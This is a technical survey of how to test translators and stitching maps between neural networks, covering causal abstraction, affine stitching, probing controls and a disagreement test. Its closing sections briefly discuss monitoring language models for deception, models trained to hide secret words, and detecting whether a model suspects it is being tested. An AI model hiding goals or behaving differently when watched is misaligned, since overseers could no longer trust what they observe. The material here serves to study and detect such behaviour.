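The strongest experimental evidence that flexible maps can do a network's work for it comes from causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One of the test tasks is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike in being the same or different:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

An obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs it on two inputs and applies an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to both activations. The researcher then takes the coordinates that are supposed to hold the first pair's result, copies their values from the second input's activation into the first's, converts the altered vector back with φ⁻¹, and runs the remaining layers. Making the same swap in the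 algorithm gives the predicted output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches this prediction.

Researchers usually restrict φ to a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction the test is empty, because every algorithm passes it on every network that meets five assumptions:

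- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts.
- Every layer gives each input a different activation.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof is similar to the recover-and-rerun argument. The map φ carries out the algorithm, whether or not the network does. Because every input has its own activation, φ can identify the input, write the algorithm's intermediate values into the chosen coordinates, and keep everything else in the spare ones. After a swap, φ⁻¹ picks an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, which exists by the third assumption.

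Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks for φ. They began with a small three-layer network that had learned the equality task. With rotations, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, so a researcher might conclude that the separate comparisons are easy to find only in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. When the network had random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80% on a task with only two possible answers.

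The result for language models was more extreme. The models read sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm stores one yes-or-no value recording whether the first or the second name is the giver. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models do not learn this task even with full training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

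Training changed how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a rotation came close only at the end. The simplest map that works is therefore more informative about a model than the best score of any map. It still doesn't prove what the model has learned, because the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task too.

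Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss whatever the network stores nonlinearly, but one who allows nonlinear maps has no principled way to decide how complex they may be.

### From algorithms to receiving models

The theorem concerns maps from a network to an algorithm, so it doesn't directly apply to maps between networks. If we treat the receiving model as the algorithm, the theorem requires both networks to give the same outputs, and two different language models don't.

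The recover-and-rerun argument rests on much weaker assumptions. The source model must produce different activations for different texts, but it doesn't have to solve any task. The map doesn't have to find activations that make the source model's later layers produce a chosen output, because its result goes to the receiving model, which can already use its own activations. The general lesson therefore holds in a stronger form, since an unrestricted map can achieve a perfect score even if the source model has learned nothing.

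Sutter and colleagues' 100% score doesn't show that a map of practical size could learn to turn an untrained model's activations into a trained model's. In their test with names, the map had to control one yes-or-no value and make the network output a name, while a translator between language models has to reproduce an activation with thousands of coordinates on any kind of text. They didn't try this harder task.

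### Simple maps can also mislead

An affine map is far too small to recover a text and run a language model on it, but it can still connect unrelated content. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched image classifiers together with a map that applies the same matrix at every image position.

One source model had learned to name ten background colours from images that contained nothing else, and the receiving model had learned to recognise greyscale digits. The researchers trained the map so that each colour led to a particular digit, then tested it on new images of plain colour. The stitched model was 100% correct at every point where they joined the two networks, while the receiving model alone was 99.0% correct on the greyscale digits. The source activations could not have contained the shape of a digit, because there were no digits in the images.

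Smith and colleagues then tried larger classifiers. In one experiment, the source model had learned to recognise photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and the receiving model identified birds from spectrograms of their song. In another, clusters of random vectors replaced the source model. In a third, the source model had learned from Stylized ImageNet, where altered textures force a model to rely on shape. The table shows the accuracy of the networks when joined at different depths, and the receiving model's accuracy on its own task.

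| Source and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the final classifier | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into photographs | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Stylized images into photographs | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to clustering. An affine map from a space with d coordinates can send up to d + 1 points to any targets, provided that the points are affinely independent. If the activations form ten tight clusters in a space with many more than ten coordinates, the map can send each cluster to a region that produces the desired answer in the receiving model. Held-out images from the same ten classes land near the same points, so accuracy on them is high too. The researchers found that accuracy fell as they added more noise around the cluster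 centres, which is expected if clustering explains the successes.

Researchers have stitched a digit classifier to itself so that it called every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2, and so on. This worked best in the later layers, where the classes are well separated. The stitched model's accuracy shows that the source separates the classes. A researcher could check this without a receiving model.

The failures in the table are harder to interpret. The researchers trained these maps for only 20 rounds without tuning them, so better maps might exist at the early layers. The model trained on stylized images was also less accurate on its own task, and its classes were probably less well separated.

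This trick is harder with language models when the test covers varied text. An affine map from Gemma-2-2B can send at most 2,305 points to arbitrary targets, and ordinary text contains far more distinctions than that. A test with only a few possible answers, such as positive or negative sentiment, protects against the trick much less.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also pass causal tests for the wrong reason. In its thought experiment, a language model has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model also has a neuron that records the gender of the subject but has no outgoing connections, so the neuron can't influence anything.

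Suppose the neuron has the value −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the number direction has the value −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The two subjects have the coordinates (−2, −1) and (2, −1). An alignment map can use the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 as its supposed feature. Along this direction, the man's activation has the value −3/√2 and the woman's has 1/√2. Replacing the man's value with the woman's adds 4/√2 along the diagonal, or (2, 2), to the man's activation, which gives (0, 1). The number coordinate is now plural, so the model outputs "are".

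The alignment map created the apparent connection between gender and the verb. Changing only the gender neuron would leave the verb singular. The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature, and report finding real ones in language models with linear maps, on verb agreement and two-digit addition. An affine map between two models could create the same kind of connection by sending the source model's gender direction to the receiving model's number direction.

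### Matching the task or matching the activation

Smith and colleagues trained their maps to produce correct answers. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that this way of training is part of the problem. They compare it with direct matching, which fits the map to the receiving model's activations. In the notation used earlier, the two methods minimise the averages of

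ℓ(g_B(f(h_A)), y) and ‖f(h_A) − h_B‖

They call the loss on the left task loss.

Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNets and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 photographs and fitted affine maps between their layers. Under a sensible measure of similarity, a layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. When two networks differ only in their random starting weights, each layer should also be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other network. The table shows how often each measure met these conditions.

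| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss, scored by accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Centred kernel alignment | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

To explain the failures, the researchers trained a detector for each layer to recognise unusual activations. When the maps were trained with task loss, the detector could usually distinguish the converted vectors from the receiving model's own activations almost perfectly, even though the stitched network gave correct answers. These maps had started from a direct match, so training on the task moved them away from it. This sometimes happened even when the researchers stitched a layer to itself and the map started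 as the identity. With direct matching, the vectors looked normal whenever the stitched network worked well.

The evidence for direct matching is weaker than the table suggests. Within a single network, direct matching is almost guaranteed a perfect score because the identity map has zero error. Between two transformers, it scores 12%, close to the 8% expected from guessing among 12 layers. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers and note that the problem may depend on the task and the model. Their finding is therefore a better argument against using task loss to measure similarity than for using direct matching between language models.

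Direct matching would still detect the clustered noise. Suppose a researcher pairs each noise cluster with the receiving model's activations for one class. The noise vectors within a cluster are unrelated to the individual photographs, so the best map sends them all to the average activation for the class. If differences between classes account for 60% of the variance in the receiving activations, R² can't exceed 0.6, even if every answer is correct. But direct matching wouldn't detect the recover-and-rerun map, because its output equals the receiving activation exactly.

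Training a map on the receiving model's own predictions, as Kvedaras and Rasymas did, makes the map more useful, but its success is then little evidence that the two models were similar to begin with. Failure is more informative. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a poor result under task loss is still evidence against functional similarity, because training optimized the map directly for the task.

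### Does success on new inputs settle the question?

One reply is that a map that only fits its training data will fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Their nonlinear maps did poorly when the test sentences used names absent from the training data. The maps that had scored 100% on random networks apparently depended on the specific names in that data.

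Testing on new examples can rule out a map that memorises, but not one that recomputes the answer. A translator that recovers the text and runs the receiving model on it succeeds on new texts for the same reason the receiving model does. The clustering trick works on new examples of familiar classes. The parasite in the thought experiment would also work on new sentences, because the inert neuron records the subject's gender in each one.

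The size of the map therefore also matters. An affine map with 8.3 million coefficients can't contain a copy of a language model with billions of parameters. If such a map predicts the receiving model's activations on varied new text, recover-and-rerun is not a plausible explanation, though it would be for a verbalizer. But even a small map can learn to link France with Paris, so the new text has to include content for which the map could not have learned the answer.

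### Do limits on complexity settle it?

Restricting translation to linear maps assumes that models store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss small recurrent networks that violate this assumption. These networks memorise a sequence by adding up one vector per symbol. Each vector's direction indicates the symbol, and its length indicates the symbol's position in the sequence. No linear subspace holds the symbol at a given position, so a linear method would miss it.

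Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly, though some features need more than one dimension. This gives only weak support for restricting the maps to linear ones in language models, because most researchers have looked for such variables with linear methods.

How complex the map should be allowed to be depends on the claim. To show that the source model contains a fact, researchers should use the simplest map that recovers it, because a complex map could have supplied the fact itself. A simple map can also miss a fact that is there, so anyone claiming that the fact is missing should try a complex map too. There is no general rule for choosing a level of complexity between these extremes. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the long debate over how complex a probe may be. Researchers never settled that debate,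 but they did propose control tasks and scores that account for complexity.

### Is control over a network enough?

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction differently, by connecting the theorem of Sutter and colleagues to an old problem in the philosophy of computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a computation only has to match a system's states under some mapping, far too many physical systems count as carrying it out. Later philosophers tried to avoid this conclusion by also requiring the system to have the right causal structure. The theorem shows that the problem remains even with that requirement if the mapping is unrestricted.

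They accept the result. If a network matches an algorithm under some map, however strange, we can use the map to intervene on the network and predict what will happen. They consider this enough to claim that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every such claim explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also let us predict what the network will do on new inputs, on variations of the task, and after further training. They expect strange maps to fail at this because such maps pick out variables that are foreign to how the network works. In support, they cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task.

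They also suggest that the strange maps are hard to find, and say that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. That seems to be true only of the algorithm that copies the first input, for which every map scored about 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for that algorithm. For the other two algorithms on the same task, the nonlinear maps were nearly perfect.

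For causal abstraction within one network, the defence largely works, because control over the network is a real achievement even if the map is complicated. But it leaves open where in the network a variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't answer that question.

The defence doesn't extend to translation between models, because inserting a converted vector gives the researcher control over only the receiving model. To support a claim about the source model, the researcher has to intervene in that model, as Belrose and colleagues did when they removed the tuned lens's most influential directions from the model's own activations.

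Geiger and colleagues also set out three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. A successful translation is evidence only for the first condition. Even an untrained network can meet that condition, since its activations differ between texts about France and texts about Italy, but no later computation uses that difference to name a capital.

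If the source model wrongly treats Lyon as the capital of France, a faithful translator should output "Lyon". The recover-and-rerun map would output "Paris" as long as the receiving model gets the capital right. Li and colleagues' verbalizer made this kind of error on the shuffled biographies.

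## Which tests separate what was carried over from what the translator added?

If a converted vector or a description contains "Paris", the output alone doesn't show whether the source model or the translator supplied it. To find out, a researcher has to run the translator again with one thing changed, such as the source model's weights or the kind of text, and compare the results. Each of these controls detects only some of the translator's additions.

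### Five controls and what they miss

The easiest control is to shuffle the pairs, so that the translator receives the activation from one text and its output is scored against another text. This detects a translator that only produces typical vectors or popular answers, because its score doesn't drop. Kotama and colleagues' adapter passed this control, since its R² fell below zero on shuffled test data. Measuring how much a map can memorise also requires refitting it on shuffled pairs and checking how well it reproduces them. Shuffling doesn't detect a translator that recovers the text from the activation and infers the rest of its output from that text, because that translator also needs the right activation.

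For verbalizers, a similar control is to count how often a secret appears in descriptions of the wrong model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this for their models with secret words. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that had a different secret. "Song" was also a frequent false alarm, but most other words rarely were. The high scores for "book" and "song" therefore came partly from the verbalizer's tendency to produce those words whatever the secret was.

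A second test for additions is to reset the source model's weights to random values and refit the map with the same data and settings. Any score that remains cannot depend on what the source model learned, and Sutter and colleagues found that some nonlinear maps still score perfectly. A lower score with random weights is harder to interpret. Training may have made the input text easier to recover from a single activation, so the translator could do better on the trained model without using anything that model inferred from the text.

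Giving the translator the input text in place of the activation shows whether the questions can be answered without the source model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, LIT did no better than this baseline. But a low baseline score can mislead, because the baseline may be weak for unrelated reasons. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 to answer LatentQA's questions from text, then gave it the text they had recovered from the activations. It averaged 0.54 on the six kinds of facts, while an ordinary copy averaged 0.64. Researchers should therefore try several baselines and keep the best one.

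Testing a translator on text from a new domain shows whether it relies on associations that hold only in the fitting data, but not whether it is only recovering the input text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained an activation oracle for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on three tasks held out of its training. It scored 92.5% at identifying languages, 85.3% on news topics and 84.1% at telling singular from plural, where guessing gives 50%. They took this as a sign that it had learned to read activations in general. But language, topic and grammatical number are all properties of the input text, so an oracle that had only learned to recover text could have done equally well.

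The most direct control is to change what the source model represents while keeping the text the same. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with Taboo models, which add a small set of trained weights to the source model, and leaves the verbalizer unchanged. Recovering the text doesn't reveal a word that the text doesn't contain, but the verbalizer could still guess the word if the text includes the model's hints.

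Researchers can also edit an activation directly. If adding a vector makes the source model answer "Lyon" instead of "Paris", the translator's reading should change in the same way, and a random vector of the same length should have no such effect. Researchers need to check the source model's own answer because a map can respond to a direction that the source model never uses, like the gender neuron in the parasite example. Passing this test shows only that the translator tracks the edited fact, and the rest of its description could still be invented.

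### The disagreement test

Most of these controls show whether a translator's output depends on the source activation, but not how much of the output does. Testing the translator on questions that the two models answer differently can give an estimate.

Suppose a source model and a verbalizer each answer 100 questions from the text alone, giving the same answer to 60 and different answers to 40. If the verbalizer ignores the activations, it still matches the source model on 60. Now suppose that with the activations it matches on 70, and that it always gives either the source model's answer or its own text-only answer. It must match on the 60 shared answers, since both options are the same there. The other 10 matches come from the 40 questions the models answered differently, so the verbalizer carried over the source model's answer on 10 of 40, or 25%.

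If a is the share of questions on which the models agree and m is the share on which the verbalizer matches the source model, then

share carried over = (m − a) / (1 − a)

Here the value is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25, or 25%. With only 40 informative questions, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%.

The formula fails if the verbalizer sometimes gives a third answer. It might match 55 of the 60 shared answers and 15 of the other 40. The total is still 70, so the formula gives 25%, but the verbalizer carried over 15 of 40, or 37.5%. Counting matches on only those 40 questions avoids this error.

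Another solution is to offer the verbalizer only the two answers and see which it picks. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a verbalizer called StateWitness that uses such forced choices for questions about deception. However, confusion can then look like transfer. If inserting any activation makes the verbalizer switch answers a quarter of the time, it will match the source model on 10 of the 40 questions without having read anything from the activation. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with activations from unrelated texts and subtract the resulting matches from the original count.

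Li and colleagues propose a dataset of this kind in their conclusion. They suggest creating disagreements by training the source model on new facts, or by using two models whose training data end at different dates, so that only one has been trained on recent events. Their shuffled biographies already come close to such a test. If we assume the source model had learned all the facts, and use LIT's average score for m and the text-only score for a, the formula gives a share between 2% and 3%.

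The test can still overestimate what was carried over if the translator was trained with the source model's own answers as labels. The translator may have learned from them that the source model calls Lyon the capital of France, and can then repeat the error whenever a question mentions France. To check for this, the researcher can train the same translator on the same answers, with text in place of activations. If this version also gives the source model's answer to some of the 40 questions, those questions are not evidence of transfer. The test also can't show whether the verbalizer read the 60 shared answers from the source model or already knew them.

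### Control tasks and selectivity

Many maps output vectors rather than answers, so tests that compare two models' conflicting answers don't apply to them. Researchers can still estimate how much of a map's score could come from its flexibility alone.

The random-label control and selectivity score used in *Model Internal Sleuthing* come from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied probes for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave each word one of 45 tags at random, and selectivity was again accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

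The table shows their results, in percent, on activations from ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so memorisation could easily explain its advantage. Shrinking the hidden layer restored much of the selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real and random tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most common way to regularise such probes, did not help consistently.

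A control task should keep any shortcut available in the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes beat their controls. For a map between models, the random targets should likewise vary with position if the receiving model's activations do.

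Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe memorised, because it leaves us unable to tell what the probe used, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural. The task gives each word one fixed tag, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

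This matters for verbalizers, which are very good at learning arbitrary associations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as the probe. It scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The disagreement test is therefore a better guide for verbalizers.

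### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels. In its setup, Alice has a list of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as short a message as possible. If both already had a trained probe p, sending the label y for activation h would take −log₂ p(y|h) bits, which is close to zero when the probe confidently predicts the correct label. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message length has to account for the probe as well.

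In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block contains t₁ labels and costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

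For example, eight yes-or-no labels might be split into blocks of two, two and four. The first block always takes 2 bits to encode. A probe that quickly finds a simple rule might give each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the last, for a total of 2.9 bits. A probe that has to memorise the labels might reach only 0.5 and 0.6, for a total of 6.9 bits. Both might be perfect after training on all eight labels, so their final accuracy would not show the difference.

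Voita and Titov's variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(y|h)

Here α is a distribution over the weights both parties agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. Weights that must be set precisely take more bits to encode.

On ELMo's first layer above the input, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, and the online code gave similar results, 96 and 515. At the input layer, the probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still took only 163 kilobits, compared with 267 for the random ones. Selectivity would have been negative there even though the real task was easier to learn.

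To apply the online code to a map between models, a researcher could replace the probability of a label with a normal density centred on the converted vector. The code length of each block then rises with its squared error, so a map that needs a lot of data before it predicts well has a longer total code. However, the code length would not include what a verbalizer learned in pretraining. If it can already predict that Paris is the capital of France, it needs few bits to encode that answer from the start. The number of bits the activations save when the verbalizer also has the input text is therefore the informative measure.

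### Usable information

The data processing inequality says that no map can increase the information an activation carries about its text, but this doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message contains everything that the original does, yet it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore defined information relative to a set V of allowed predictors:

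H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f(y | x) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

The second line is the usable information, the amount by which X improves the best allowed prediction of Y. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every function. If V contains only linear regressions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of Y.

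In the compass example, quadratic predictors can use all the information about cos 2t, and affine predictors can use none of it. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when a map does part of the predictor's computation, just as decrypting a message makes it readable.

One test is to train linear probes for the same fact on the source activations and on the converted vectors. If the fact is much easier to read after conversion, the map has probably done part of the computation. An affine map can't produce such an increase, because a linear probe of its output is also a linear probe of the source activation. But the test doesn't detect relabelling. If a map turns the source model's direction for France into the receiving model's direction for Paris, a linear probe for "the capital is Paris" works equally well before and after conversion.

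Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, applied the idea to maps between networks. Let A be the source activation, B the receiving model's own activation, and V the receiving model's later layers with or without an allowed map in front. They proved that

I_V(B → Y | A) = max(0, best stitched loss − native loss)

The left side is what the receiving model's activation adds to the prediction of Y beyond what an allowed map can get from the source activation. For Chen and colleagues' Gemma pair, the stitched loss was 0.92 higher than the larger model's own loss. They didn't train the map to minimise the loss, so 0.92 is an upper bound on the left side for affine maps.

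Allowing more kinds of maps cannot worsen the best stitched loss or the best R². Two models can therefore look different when compared with rotations alone but similar when compared with neural networks, so a similarity score means little unless we know which maps it allows. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers and found that R² was always highest for affine maps, lower for rotations with rescaling, and lowest for pure rotations.

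They also argue that researchers need maps in both directions. A layer's output can be computed perfectly from its input, but the reverse may be impossible if the layer discards something. If a translation from source to receiver works, the source activation contains what the receiver needs. Only a map back can show whether the translation lost part of the source activation. In their experiments, stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other. Networks also matched better on 20 broad classes of photographs than on the 100 narrow classes within them, so a translator that passes a sentiment test may still fail on more detailed questions.

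### Swapping parts of activations in both directions

Ordinary stitching replaces the whole receiving activation, so the map can use any direction in the source model, including those that don't affect the source model's behaviour. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) restricts the exchange to a part that should matter in both models.

Each model gets its own rotation Q, combined with an overall change of scale. The rotation moves the shared content into the first few coordinates and everything else into the remaining ones. To carry content from model A to model B, Grant rotates both activations, copies the shared coordinates from A to B, and rotates the result back:

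h_B′ = Q_B⁻¹((I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A)

D keeps the shared coordinates and sets the others to zero. If the rotated activations are (5, 1) in A and (3, 7) in B, and the first coordinate holds a count, swapping A's first coordinate into B gives (5, 7). Model B should then behave as if the count were five, with everything else unchanged.

Training uses swaps from A to B, from B to A and within each model. The swaps within a model encourage the rotations to separate content that affects behaviour from content that doesn't. Grant reports the accuracy of the worst direction, so a high score requires success in every direction.

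The main experiments used small networks that receive between 1 and 20 symbols and must then produce the same number of responses. Swapping counts worked between recurrent networks that differed only in their random seed. Between recurrent networks and transformers, the swaps mostly failed even though centred kernel alignment was high. Earlier work had found that these transformers recount the symbols at every step, so replacing one activation can't change their count, a difference the similarity measure did not detect.

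Stitching also looked more successful than it should have. It worked almost perfectly with a matrix of rank 2, while the swaps needed about four dimensions. Grant's explanation is that a stitching map can use directions that the source model does not, and only has to produce one adequate vector for each behaviour.

Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model on toxic or non-toxic text. Exchanging activations worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but it did not work significantly better between two non-toxic models than between mixed pairs. This test is only a proof of concept, with three training runs of each type.

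Grant acknowledges that Model Alignment Search can't guarantee that the shared coordinates are free of irrelevant content. The method also needs a behaviour that both models can carry out. It allows other invertible functions in place of rotations, but sufficiently flexible ones would bring back the problem Sutter and colleagues found, where an alignment map can carry out the task by itself.

### Comparing what the models ignore

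Suppose one image model recognises only colour and another only shape. If every red object in the fitting data is round and every blue one is square, a map from red to round and from blue to square works perfectly on that data, and so does its reverse. To expose the mismatch, a researcher needs images that the source model cannot distinguish but the receiving model can, such as a red circle and a red square.

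In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (ICML 2026), Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg generate such images automatically. They start with random noise and adjust it until it produces nearly the same activation in the source model as a real photograph. They then fit the map on these artificial images, using the receiving model's own response to each one as the target, and test it on ordinary photographs. If the receiving model ignores the same differences between the artificial image and the photograph as the source model does, it responds to both in the same way, and the map learns the right conversion. Otherwise, the targets are wrong and the map fails.

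The main experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. One source model was trained on images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class, and it performed barely better than chance without that pixel. Ordinary stitching into a normal classifier still gave high agreement in the deep layers. With the artificial images, agreement quickly fell to chance, but it fell much less when the source was a normal classifier trained from a different random start.

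Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested whether a map would use a clue that neither model had learned. They added pixels that revealed the class to the images used for fitting. They then compared agreement on test images with the same pixels and on test images with the pixels reassigned to different classes. Ordinary stitching did worse after the reassignment, so the map had learned to use the pixels. Fitting on the artificial images greatly reduced this drop, often to almost nothing. Reassigning a clue is a useful control for any translator because it needs no artificial inputs.

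The new method helped only when its targets came from the receiving model. With the correct class labels as targets, it did no better than ordinary stitching, because the labels contain no information about how the receiving model responds to the artificial images. On transformers, matching the receiving model's final outputs gave higher agreement than matching its activations, but also left more room for exploiting the pixels.

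All these results come from image classifiers. Language models are harder to test this way because text can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can. Two different texts also almost never have exactly the same activation, according to the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. A version of the test for language models would have to search for texts with nearly equal source activations, and its results would depend on how close two activations must be to count as equal.

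### An order for testing a new translator

It makes sense to start with the tests that need no retraining and use their results to choose the questions for the tests that do.

1. Shuffle the test pairs, then score the translator on text from a new domain. If the shuffled score is nearly as good as the original, there is no transfer to explain.
2. Run the text-only baselines. Their answers also show where the source model and the translator disagree.
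3. Refit the translator on an untrained source model and on random targets. If it does almost as well on either, its original score is weak evidence about the source model.
4. Run the disagreement test, with activations from unrelated texts as a control.
5. Change a fact in the source model, confirm that its own answers change, and check whether the reading follows.
6. If the claim is that two models work alike, fit the reverse map, swap parts of activations in both directions, and compare what the models ignore.

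A translator could pass all six tests and still misread a particular activation. The disagreement test estimates a rate over many questions, so it can't identify which of the 60 shared answers came from the source model. The tests also don't establish that the source model uses everything a translator reads from it. Changing one fact shows this only for that fact, so every other reading needs its own intervention in the source model.

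The least certain claims are those without a known answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. Researchers can train a model to hold a secret and measure how often a translator finds it, but a deliberately trained secret may be much easier to read than a suspicion that arose on its own. The success rate on planted secrets may therefore not apply to the readings researchers most want to check.
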